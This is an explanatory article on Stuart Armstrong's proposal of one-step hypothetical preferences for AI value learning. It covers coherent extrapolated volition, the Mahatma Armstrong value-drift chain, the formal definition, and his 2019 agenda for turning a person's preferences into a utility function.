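# Stuart Armstrong's one-step hypothetical preferences

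## Extrapolated volition and why Armstrong distrusted it

One-step hypothetical preferences are a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for how an AI should work out what a person wants in situations they have never faced. The AI would estimate how the person, more or less as they are today, would react to one short, new question, and would count that reaction as evidence of their preferences. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong described this as a minimal extrapolation, the first tentative step of a much more ambitious scheme called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He had objected to CEV's later steps since 2013.

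An AI that acts for someone will eventually face a situation that nothing in the person's past covers. For example, someone who has never had the chance to copy their own mind has made no choices about it and may have no opinion either. What people say, choose and later regret are rough guides to what they want, and in ordinary life these guides tend to agree. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong argued that they can conflict in extreme and unprecedented situations, and that CEV can give yet another answer. The AI then needs a criterion for choosing among them, and it generally can't ask the person.

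Watching the person for longer does not supply the criterion. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled a human as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the human wants, and the planner p, which includes all the human's biases, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help much. If (p, R) fits, so does the reversed pair (−p, −R), which is about as complex, because someone who pursues a goal with ordinary human competence behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and plans backwards. They also proved that, given a reasonable computer language for measuring complexity, the simplest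 explanations include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and happens to act this way. Their arguments that a sensible explanation would be more complex than these are mostly qualitative, as they admit, but the reversal alone means that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

CEV is one candidate for the missing rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition. The step from decision to volition is small enough here to go unnoticed. In the next example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer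 who has never heard of AI and has to specify the code of a safe one. He would need years of education first, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become.

Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want under four idealising conditions:

- *If we knew more.* This is the case of the diamond.
- *If we thought faster*, which he stretches to include thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one.
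- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives a public-spirited reason, but the real motive is hatred, and Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* People form their values in company, so the AI has to model them influencing one another.

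The AI would then act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that could be rewritten or replaced according to those wishes.

He used three measures to describe any extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with nothing known today that settles it. Muddle is how much the volition contradicts itself, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, the volition would seem obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, your present self would find it incomprehensible.

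Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated selves to have less authority the more distant they were, and to lose it faster when recommending something than when warning against it. Suppose, in his example, that our extremely distant selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the same paper, however, Yudkowsky came to worry that such rules would make it too hard for humanity to escape the programmers' first attempt, so he made them optional features of the initial design.

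### From Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7

Armstrong published his objection in June 2013, in a LessWrong post titled *Mahatma Armstrong*. He saw no reason to trust humanity's extrapolated volition or his own. To show why, he imagined a series of selves, each of whom produces the next by editing his own values.

1. Armstrong 1, the present man, wants to value other people more than he does.
2. Armstrong 2 wants to go further. He makes himself a perfectly altruistic utilitarian towards humans, and raises his concern for animals.
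3. Armstrong 3 asks why humans should count for more than animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that sentience has no clear definition, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the edge of life just as blurred (viruses are the awkward case) and resolves to value everything worthwhile, art and beauty included.
6. Armstrong 6 reflects that the right beholder could find beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything.
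7. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil, because animals eat each other and living things destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to end all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Every self in the chain approves of the change he makes, but the first would be appalled by the last. This is consistent because Armstrong 1 may endorse Armstrong 2, and each version may endorse the next, without Armstrong 1 endorsing Armstrong 7. Armstrong wrote that you might trust the person you want to be to act well without trusting them to want to become the right person in turn, especially after several such changes.

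A defender of CEV can answer that Armstrong 7 is still special because he is at the end of a path Armstrong 1 wanted to follow. Armstrong replied first that values don't gain authority just by developing from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values, and nobody would think that starting from his values gave the results authority. Second, once he knows where the path leads, he has a reason to change it, perhaps by not becoming more altruistic or by leaving his own motivations alone. He claimed only that this kind of value drift, a step-by-step change to a point the original person would reject, is possible. It could also end in complete indifference, or in a negative utilitarianism that counts only suffering. Because of this possibility, he wanted his initial values to prevail wherever they conflicted greatly with the later ones.

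Yudkowsky's own proposal gives some protection against Armstrong 7. His 2004 rule would heavily discount a drastic instruction from a self so many steps away, and he also required the extrapolation to track its growing distance as each wiser self revised the meaning of wisdom. But he had already made the discount optional. His grades of distance also sort volitions by how hard they are to explain, and Armstrong 1 easily understands what Armstrong 7 wants. If honest argument would never persuade Armstrong 1, none of the three grades describes his case.

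### Where the chain should break

Much of the discussion under Armstrong's post concerned where the sequence goes wrong. One commenter suggested showing the sequence to the AI as an example of what CEV should not do. Yudkowsky replied as the AI, which notes the example and asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In the continuation, the human admits to not being clever enough to say and asks for a small intelligence upgrade. The AI agrees and asks for the general rule that separates safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

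It is hard to identify the faulty step, as the commenters' answers show. One blamed the first step, since "more altruism" does not specify a single direction of change. Another blamed the third, where concern becomes equal across creatures, and someone else blamed the last. They had no shared rule for finding the error, so a designer could hardly have written one into an AI. This is a bigger problem for any plan to repair CEV by listing its errors than for Armstrong's argument, because he can deny the final self authority over the first self without finding the faulty step.

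Several people thought the example too silly to support the argument. The commenter moridinamael observed that Armstrong 5's decision to value all worthwhile things is circular, and that selves who grow more intelligent at each stage, as CEV requires, should catch such mistakes. That is a fair criticism of the story, but Armstrong's general claim requires only some chain in which every step looks reasonable to the self who takes it. He told another critic to substitute a different drift if this one was unconvincing. Greater intelligence makes reasoning errors rarer, but it doesn't determine which values to adopt when no error is involved.

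Lukas Gloor replied that Armstrong 1 has not yet heard the arguments that moved the later selves, so he is in no position to vote on the result. Gloor added that Armstrong 1's own values, properly thought through, may already imply something he would find just as absurd. He agreed that an AI that produced this particular sequence must have gone wrong, but he based that on the bad reasoning at each step, not on the shocking conclusion. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in 2004 when he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists.

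Gloor and Armstrong disagree about what happens at each step. Gloor assumes that every step is sound and accords with the deepest values of Armstrong 1. On that assumption, the later selves discover what he was committed to all along, and his horror comes from ignorance. In Armstrong's story, the selves change what they care about. Armstrong 1 had no false belief comparable to "the diamond is in box A", and more information alone would not turn him into Armstrong 7. Real moral thinking involves both discovering and changing one's values, often mixed together, and CEV has no agreed test for telling them apart.

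One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a test: simulate an argument between the first self and the seventh, and accept the seventh's values if the first is convinced. Another asked whether hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation would count as convincing. The proposer then barred any method that the listener would call unfair if he had all the facts. Someone replied that deciding which facts are morally relevant is a large part of the original problem, so an AI that could already do that would not need CEV.

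Moridinamael also took "coherent" to mean that each self must approve the next. Armstrong 2 would plead his case to Armstrong 1, and the process would move on to Armstrong 3 only if the plea succeeded. If each self needs approval only from the one before, this is still the original chain, with an approval added at each step. But moridinamael also said that nobody should delete Armstrong 1, since he is the only possible basis for coherence. If Armstrong 1 stays in place and judges every later self, the approvals become a real safeguard, and he would block Armstrong 7. However, he would also have to judge selves far better at arguing than he is, so the problem of manipulation returns.

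The commenter nigerweiss made the suggestion closest to what Armstrong later proposed. The AI could treat any change to your values as an action with consequences, trace where it would eventually lead, and refuse the first change if you would dislike the final result. Nigerweiss recognised the drawback that a committed racist would never accept a less racist version of his own values, however much he learned. The proposed compromise was to allow only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self, so that their values could not drift far enough to become horrifying. In Armstrong's sequence, a cap of two steps stops at Armstrong 3, who is perfectly altruistic towards humans and has begun to care about animals. A cap of three stops at Armstrong 4, who counts all sentient creatures equally. Many people would find either set of values demanding, but neither Armstrong 3 nor Armstrong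 4 wants to end life.

The cap has a great advantage over the other suggestions because it needs no rule for spotting the bad step. But it does need a definition of a step, and nigerweiss gave none, so a single large enough revision could make the whole change at once. Nigerweiss also allowed the capped extrapolation to raise or lower the cap afterwards, so an Armstrong 3 who wanted to keep going could allow himself more steps.

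### Thinking for ten thousand years

Armstrong later generalised the objection in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*. He grouped CEV with other processes that stop when the end point meets some condition. For CEV, the condition is that the idealised person sees no further need to change. Such a condition is local, in that it doesn't depend on the starting point or the route, so even very mild pressure can carry the process a long way before it stops.

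Proposals that let an idealised self, or a simulated copy, think for a very long time before answering have the same weakness. In *Would I think for ten thousand years?* (2019), Armstrong responded to the common argument that nobody can object to delegating the thinking, since building safe AI requires a great deal of it anyway. He distinguished two kinds of thinking. He considered it fairly safe to have ten copies of himself each spend a subjective week on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample, but he thought a copy that spent ten thousand years on morality would risk value drift. For the cases in between, he suggested judging by common-sense features, such as how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it concerns and how much information is returned.

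This narrows the 2013 objection so that it no longer counts against reflection itself. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, asked why anyone had to solve the problem now, when the idealised self could devote its first few years to guarding against drift. Armstrong answered that he had kept finding flaws in such schemes that their inventors had missed, and that he barely trusted himself to find the rest while inside one. He said nobody would accept a plan to shut safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and adopt whatever they came up with, yet people worry less when the house is a simulation. Wei Dai accepted much of this, but pointed out that the real world may soon be just as alien and likely to distort people's values, so a well-designed virtual environment might be the safer place to think.

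Another commenter asked what the alternative was, since acting after less thought is also risky. They suggested running many slightly different copies for between a week and ten thousand years, and checking how far their answers agree before reading any of them. Agreement would be somewhat reassuring, but someone in the 2013 thread had already noted that if very many moral starting points lead to only a few end points, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do.

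## What a one-step hypothetical is

Armstrong had posted *One-step hypothetical preferences* by 28 January 2019, when he followed it with a worked example about the price of a violin. The proposal starts from the fact that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. While writing the post, Armstrong was thinking about how to get his ideas across, not about his moral views, personal safety, politics or taste in music. He could have brought any of these to mind at once if asked. Wei Dai had made a similar point about translators, who have a great deal of trained knowledge that they cannot find by introspection but that surfaces when they see the kind of words and sentences they trained on.

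An AI that considered only a person's current thoughts would miss almost everything they want. It also needs to consider what they would think if prompted. Armstrong's formal setup first describes a single judgement, then the prompts that would produce judgements.

### The formal definition

Let W be the set of all possible worlds. People compare situations inside a mental model M rather than comparing whole worlds. M contains a limited number of properties P₁, …, Pₙ, and each property Pᵢ takes a value from a domain Dᵢ.

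Armstrong's example is someone gossiping about four friends, A, X, Y and Z. For each of the six possible pairs, the model has a yes-or-no property for whether those two are sleeping together. It also has two more properties per pair, one for what each of the other two friends believes about them, each with three possible values (they are, they aren't, don't know). That makes eighteen properties, with about 34 million possible combinations of values.

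Gossip is much less specific than that. Armstrong represents it with a *basic set of states*, which gives the values still open for each property: S = S₁ × … × Sₙ, where each Sᵢ is a subset of Dᵢ. If Sᵢ is the whole of Dᵢ, the property is unconstrained. If someone remarks that X is sleeping with Y, that A doesn't realise it, and that A wrongly believes Y is sleeping with Z, this constrains only four of the eighteen properties. A general set of states is a union of basic ones, which allows for thoughts of the form "either this or that". Σ is the collection of all these sets.

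The model also has to refer to something outside the person's head, so a function g maps each set of states in Σ to the set of worlds in W that it describes. Armstrong assumes that g exists but gives no method for finding it.

The preference itself is a function J, which takes two sets of states and returns a real number:

J: Σ × Σ → ℝ

J is *partial*, meaning that it gives a number for only some pairs, although it must cover at least one pair in a non-trivial way. It is also *antisymmetric*, so J(S, T) = −J(T, S). If S is better than T by some amount, T is worse than S by the same amount. Here, the person prefers S if J(S, T) is positive and T if it is negative, and the size of J(S, T) gives the intensity, or weight, of the preference. For example, if S is the gossip above, and T is the same except that A knows the truth about Y and Z, someone who values honesty might judge J(S, T) = −1.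 Armstrong admits that the weight is difficult to define, and the −1 means little until someone fixes a scale. He later called a judgement of this kind a partial preference.

Now for the prompts. A *hypothetical* is a possible short intervention that would cause someone to use a mental model and pass judgement within it. For example, a friend might ask them a question, or something on a television in the background might catch their attention. Let K be the set of all pairs (M, J), and let Q(t) be the set of short interventions that could happen at time t. There is then a map

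f: Q(t) → K

which takes each intervention to the model and judgement it would trigger. The map is counterfactual, since almost none of these interventions will ever happen.

The person only has to think, not say anything. Armstrong distinguishes his hypotheticals on this point from a related definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Requiring only thought helps because people often say what is polite or expected while thinking something else. But it also means that a transcript of someone's answers is only indirect evidence about f.

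Nobody could test a person on every possible intervention, so Armstrong would have the AI estimate f, then estimate the person's preferences from the result. He expects even a perfect f to be full of contradictions, because two phrasings of the same question can trigger different models, or different judgements within the same model. The reaction can also depend on who asks the question and when.

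### Short, soon and first

Armstrong thinks that instinctive reactions are informative too, but some moments are bad for reflection, so he widens the window from a single moment to a period of perhaps a week. Q(t, u) is the set of short interventions that could happen between times t and u, where each is the first in that period. The map f then goes from Q(t, u) to K.

Armstrong requires that the intervention and the period both be short, and that no other intervention come earlier in the period. He wants the person's response to be as close as possible to an unvarnished first reaction, so that the AI reflects the person's values and has little power to change them.

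Each limit prevents a different way of steering someone. A long intervention could be a course of persuasion, or a whole education. A long period would give the person time to become someone else before the question was asked. The condition about coming first matters most for the worry behind the Mahatma Armstrong story. Without it, an AI could ask a hundred mild questions in a row, each nudging the person a little, and record the last answer as their preference. Under this condition, the AI instead considers many alternative versions of the week and asks the same unprompted person one question in each, so no answer can influence another.

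This also partly defines "step", which the commenter who wanted to cap extrapolation at two or three steps had left undefined. A step is one short prompt and the reaction to it. The definition is still loose, because Armstrong sets no maximum length, and even a single sentence can be badly slanted. But the AI gains less from slanted questions than it might seem, because f also covers neutral wordings and wordings slanted the other way. To influence the result, the AI would have to adjust how much each answer counts.

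### Old questions and new ones

So far, the definition covers any question, including "do you like jazz?" Armstrong calls the usual sort of question a *zero-step hypothetical*. The person already has an answer and only needs to recall it.

A *one-step hypothetical* raises an issue the person has not considered before. It might be a philosophical thought experiment, such as the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) or the repugnant conclusion (that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one). It might be an idea that cuts across their usual political loyalties. Or it might ask whether a category covers a borderline case. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them today.

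Most people have views about human rights, but they have never needed to decide whether "human" includes a close relative of our species, because there are none left. Someone who hears the question has to choose a model quickly. They may think of the tribe as an isolated people, which makes rights seem obvious, or as an endangered species, which suggests reserves and protection. Someone could sincerely use either model, and the wording of the question could easily decide which one comes to mind.

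This reaction is a judgement that did not exist before the question, but the person making it has not changed. Armstrong asks what they would think on first meeting the problem, whereas CEV is based on what they would think if they were smarter and better informed.

In practice, informing someone is harder to separate from changing them. A person who has never heard of Neanderthals needs some facts before they can react, for example that Neanderthals made tools and interbred with our ancestors. Those facts favour one answer, while an explanation focused on anatomical differences would favour the other. Armstrong doesn't say how much background a single step may contain.

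### Pricing a violin

The follow-up post, *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), applies the idea to a more mundane case, in which an AI tries to estimate how much a person would pay for a small violin. It considers many hypothetical questions, put to her at different times and in different words, and the prices she would give vary widely. The obvious way to reconcile them is to take the mean, about 5.5 in Armstrong's example.

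He then points out that she gives different prices in the morning, around midday and in the evening, and that her price also changes if the question accurately describes the violin as "handmade". The following prices are invented, but they show the same patterns and have the same mean.

| Time of day | Ordinary description | Described as handmade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 |
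| Midday | 5, 5, 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Evening | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

The ten prices add up to 55, so their mean is 5.5. Only two of them come from the evening, and if the AI gives the three times of day equal weight, the estimate rises to about 5.8. If it decides that she is most herself in the evening and uses only those two prices, the estimate is 7.5. If it treats her reaction to "handmade" as temporary enthusiasm and drops those three prices, the mean of the other seven is about 4.9.

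Which of these is right depends on which answers best represent her, and more questions would not settle that, because the AI already has all the answers it could use. Armstrong would look to her meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences. For example, she may think that she is stingy before breakfast, or that craftsmanship really does matter to her. Presumably the AI would have to learn these through hypotheticals too, and she might well judge her morning preferences more favorably if asked in the morning.

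All this assumes that the AI can find out what she would say in a great many counterfactual situations. Armstrong thought that an AI with a good enough model of her brain might simulate the answers. Without one, it could ask one question, or at most two, before her attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further data. (The commenter tailcalled asked whether the later answers might actually be the better ones, since people usually expect longer thought to improve an opinion.)

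The AI can make only a crude guess from one answer. It can do better if it has watched her value other things, because people probably don't value each new object from scratch, with a fresh set of biases. Suppose her other purchases show that in the morning she prices things about 27% below her average. If she says 4 in the morning, the AI can correct the figure to about 5.5, the mean of all ten prices. This works only if violins are like the other things she buys. If her grandfather played the violin, for example, the correction could be badly wrong.

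### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

A commenter on the original post doubted that preferences are antisymmetric. If someone prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, then J(apple, orange) is positive today and negative tomorrow, so no single J seems to describe this person.

Armstrong replied that this was another example of a conditional preference. He gave a fuller answer in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, posted in June 2019. Someone might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or want an orange only because they have been eating apples all week. Formally, the model needs another property, such as "I have eaten apples all week". The person prefers the apple when its value is "no" and the orange when it is "yes". These preferences compare different pairs of states, so they do not conflict.

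The formalism can handle the simple reversal without the extra property. Antisymmetry applies only within a single J, and f can assign one J to a question asked today and a different J to the same question asked tomorrow. This leaves an inconsistency over time, which Armstrong had accepted from the start.

The commenter had anticipated this repair and was still uneasy. If a relevant property is so easy to overlook in a choice between two pieces of fruit, people will presumably overlook others, and an AI built on this formalism might too. The commenter also suspected that "preference" just names a pattern in how people act, rather than anything in the mind. After Armstrong's reply, the commenter agreed that conditional preferences improved on simpler models, but counted them as neutral evidence on whether the approach was good enough for aligning an AI. This is the more serious part of the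 objection, and adding properties one at a time does not answer it.

Armstrong raised a harder version of the fruit example. Suppose he wants apples now and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he will still want apples then. If asked today about tomorrow's fruit, he would give a sincere but mistaken answer. He called this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

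In theory, he thought, meta-preferences could solve the problem even at a single moment. The person might want to be free to follow different tastes at different times, or might want variety in general. An AI that knew this would not hold them to today's forecast. Meta-preferences can also be conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who wants to stop believing in a cause if putting it into practice leads to disasters. But the AI can learn from a meta-preference for variety only that it should leave room for a change of taste. It still has to find out what the new taste is, probably by waiting until tomorrow.

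### Does the question create the answer?

The commenter Avturchin asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, which they then stick to in order to stay consistent. He could imagine giving a random answer about the Neanderthal tribe and later rationalising it.

In a reply added to *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong said he expected answers to one-step hypotheticals to contradict one another more often than answers to ordinary questions do, depending on phrasing and timing. But he did not expect them to be completely random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would also be informative. If someone favours rights for the Neanderthals under nearly every wording, the AI has learned something fairly stable about that person. If their answer changes whenever the question says "species" instead of "people", the AI has learned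 that they have no settled view, and which considerations sway them in each direction.

Armstrong said that later rationalising wasn't really relevant, because the AI would not carry out all these interventions. A person who never hears a question can't become attached to their answer. But people could still rationalise their answers to the one or two questions the AI does ask, and they may have spent years defending any past answers from which it learns to estimate f.

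Experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice, suggest that Avturchin's worry is realistic. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions. They used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements each person had already rated, then asked the participants to explain their ratings. In all, 69% missed at least one reversal, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. A confident defence of an answer is therefore weak evidence that the person held the view beforehand. However, the researchers misled people about answers they had already given, which a one-step hypothetical does not do. Armstrong also wants the initial judgement, not the defence that follows it.

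A short exchange with an AI can also move opinions that people already hold. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

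Neither study tested Armstrong's proposal. The chatbots were trying to persuade over several turns of conversation, which his limits are meant to rule out. Most of the voters also already had a firm preference, which someone hearing about the Neanderthal tribe for the first time would not. A single neutral question puts much less pressure on people than a chatbot trying to persuade them, but people without a firm preference are also much easier to sway, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

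## How the 2019 research agenda uses the answers

In June 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda on LessWrong for turning the preferences of one person, H, into a utility function, U_H, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The agenda defines H's basic preferences at a given time as the judgements H would make in answer to one-step hypotheticals. The rest of it covers how to screen, combine and correct these preferences to produce U_H. Armstrong estimated a better than 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

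The definition also avoids a problem Armstrong had earlier identified with Mindermann, that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. The agenda starts from partial preferences, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)", each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect. These judgements are mental, so they can differ between two people who act alike. Armstrong calls counting them as preferences a normative assumption, meaning that he chose to do so and facts about the brain did not require it.

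Armstrong explains in a footnote that a "one-step" question may concern something "removed from the human's immediate experience", such as being in space with your family, but should not need "lengthy descriptions that could sway the human's opinions by hearing them". A short question can still be about something very strange, and Armstrong includes questions about heaven and hell and about what to do if plants were conscious, so the agenda needs rules beyond keeping the questions short.

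### Keeping one step from becoming many

A short question can start a long train of thought. Armstrong's example is the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Should ten firefighters go in to save it if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die?

Armstrong wrote out his own reasoning. He doubted the relic was genuine but valued it as a medieval artefact. He noticed that he didn't miss historical objects lost in earlier disasters, though millions of people might appreciate this one in future. He treated the risk as roughly equivalent to one certain death, and took into account that firefighters accept such risks and are probably young. He decided the relic wasn't worth it, but said that a lower risk or a more valuable object would change his mind.

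Armstrong does not count this verdict as a partial preference, because it combines many simple ones using meta-preferences about how to reason, such as the decision to treat the gamble as a single death. A simple partial preference would be the immediate judgement that no mere object is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten lives. The AI should collect these simple judgements and combine them itself. Otherwise a person could reason their way from one judgement to the next, as the selves in the Mahatma Armstrong story did, and the AI would record only their final judgement. But Armstrong gives no test for when a judgement is simple, and a quick answer can rest on several unstated considerations.

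Questions about a distant situation raise a different problem, because the person who answers is not the person who would be in it. In a post from March 2019, Armstrong imagined someone, X, who is well off, and compared three statements:

- If X were poor, X would put spending ahead of saving.
- X says, "If I were poor, I would put saving ahead of spending."
- X says that, once poor, X would simply ask an accountant which plan suits poor people.

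The AI can discard the remark about the accountant, since it rests on a mistake about what being poor is like. X's statement about saving is an accurate report of what X thinks now, and it is the kind of answer a one-step hypothetical would produce. But X would think differently once poor, and might resent being bound by the opinion of a richer past self. X doesn't have the preference for spending now and may never have it, which makes it hard to treat as X's real preference. It could also depend on whether X became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI that relied on it could influence the preferences it was supposed to learn by choosing how X became poor.

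Armstrong expected a good synthesis to reach an acceptable result whether it favoured what X says now or what X would want later, and he did not choose between them. This approach relies heavily on the synthesis, since the two answers recommend opposite policies.

Someone might have the meta-preference "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it". They could express this in answer to a single short question, but an AI that acted on it could then expose them to the long persuasion that the one-step limit is meant to exclude. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person is enough to meet its condition. He also suggests that this meta-preference might cancel itself out, because many theories can be made to sound convincing, but that could happen only if the AI considered the rival theories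 as well.

### Strange situations count for less

Armstrong would generally give less weight to judgements about extreme situations. His post *Partial preferences and models* helps explain why, although he later replaced its mathematics. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home can ignore the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe, but only while these stay within a normal range. Voyager 2 would matter if it were about to land on their head. Extreme hypotheticals disturb many of these background assumptions at once. For example, a conscious plant might no longer be a plant in the sense that people's present attitudes to plants assume.

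The discount applies even when the person feels certain. Some reactions to extreme situations are also mistaken, as when people wrongly imagine that achieving a goal will give them lasting satisfaction.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gave the example of a subspecies of human bred to be slaves, who strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Our intuitions about this case conflict. Most objections to slavery involve coercion, but these people want to be slaves. People also normally enjoy what they want at least to some extent, and these people don't particularly. Armstrong thought that large losses were more likely than large gains in such cases, so the agenda gives ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value, which other considerations can outweigh.

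Armstrong considers the world of *Star Trek* morally familiar, because its characters make decisions using concepts we already have, so this is not a general bias against the future. He would be more cautious about a world of uploaded minds that resemble the original people but have lost something in the copying, since human flourishing might have ended there without anyone being able to tell.

In his *Full toy model for preference learning*, this caution depends on what else is in the utility function. A robot sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) into bins. Then strange objects arrive on the conveyor belt, some alive and some glowing, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If its utility function only rewards putting bleggs and rubes in the right bins, it has no reason to press the button. If the function also penalizes letting rubes leave the room, the robot may press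 the button, because some of the strange objects might count as rubes.

The AI can't avoid asking about strange situations, however. Armstrong explained in *Relative exchange rate between preferences* that he wanted to copy how people actually trade off their preferences, which requires the AI to imagine them in quite distant situations. For example, most people never have to choose between their closest friendship and their country's independence, so their lives contain little evidence of how much of one they would give up for the other. The discount therefore applies to some of the answers that the synthesis most needs.

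### Adding up the answers

The AI first groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group to cover all possible worlds, though only on its own narrow subject. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft, but it would have no bearing on music. The AI then puts the generalised preferences on a common scale. At the time of his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong gave the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. Finally, it multiplies each preference by its weight and adds up the results. (Preferences about one's own identity seemed more fragile to him, so by default he would combine them in a way that avoids sacrificing any one of them completely.)

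Armstrong expects that adding preferences together will resolve most contradictions, since two preferences are rarely exact opposites. He suggests, for example, that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Someone who wants to be more generous would have their generous preferences strengthened, but such a vague wish need not override a strong love for a particular person. People can also have meta-preferences about the synthesis itself, such as wanting it to give extra weight to simple principles.

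The discount for extreme situations can decide the result. Suppose that someone's ordinary preferences give policy A a support of 3 and policy B a support of 2, and that their answer about an extreme situation adds 6 to B. Without a discount, B wins 8 to 3. If the AI multiplies the extreme answer by 0.1, it adds only 0.6, and A wins 3 to 2.6. B wins only if the multiplier is above one sixth. The agenda doesn't specify how much lower the weight should be, so two designers could both follow it and choose different policies for the same person.

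Armstrong defends this by arguing that the details should not matter too much. He told the Future of Life Institute that shifting a person's values from an even split between total and average utilitarianism to a 45–55 split could produce a very different future, but that if the even split was acceptable, the 45–55 split should be too. (Total utilitarianism aims for the largest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism for the highest average.) On this view, it may be tolerable for the AI to choose either A or B, as long as neither is a disaster.

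This defence is weaker when the extreme answer is a warning. Suppose instead that ordinary preferences favour B by 4 to 3, but the person's reaction to an extreme consequence of B takes 6 away from B's score. Without a discount, A wins by 3 to −2. With a multiplier of 0.1, B wins by 3.4 to 3. Yudkowsky's 2004 rule would have discounted distant recommendations faster than distant warnings, whereas Armstrong's discount applies equally to both. Armstrong's slight penalty for ambiguous situations might be enough to change the result here, but he didn't fix its size either.

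Simple addition has its own fault, which Armstrong pointed out in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. Suppose each comparison adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser, and someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and coffee to milk, all with a weight of 1. Tea wins once and scores ½. Coffee loses once and wins twice, so it also scores ½, even though the person prefers tea to coffee. If they also prefer coffee to juice, coffee overtakes tea.

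More one-step questions comparing tea with water, milk and juice might fill the gaps, but the person may answer them by combining comparisons they have already made, which would be a composite judgement. In his *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong switched to a formula that in effect fits a single scale whose differences match the stated weights as closely as possible. On such a scale, tea would be one point above coffee, and coffee one point above the rest.

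Either method needs reliable weights. A commenter on the toy model noted that people struggle to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and often don't realise it. The commenter wanted the AI to learn about such errors from evidence other than survey answers. Asking the same question in many ways, as Armstrong proposes, would expose inconsistent answers but not an error that affects every answer equally.

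### Wei Dai on generalising

Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to generalise partial preferences, "with all the usual current problems". Wei Dai could not see how. He valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem. He added that people seem to approach such problems by doing philosophy, so perhaps researchers should work out what doing philosophy involves and teach it to an AI.

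Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do this yet. But he thought the problem belonged to a different part of the agenda, symbol grounding, which is about connecting the concepts in someone's head with things in the world. His approach to grounding is empirical. If a pattern of brain activity is supposed to mean "rabbit", it should help predict when there is a rabbit nearby or when the person is about to talk about rabbits.

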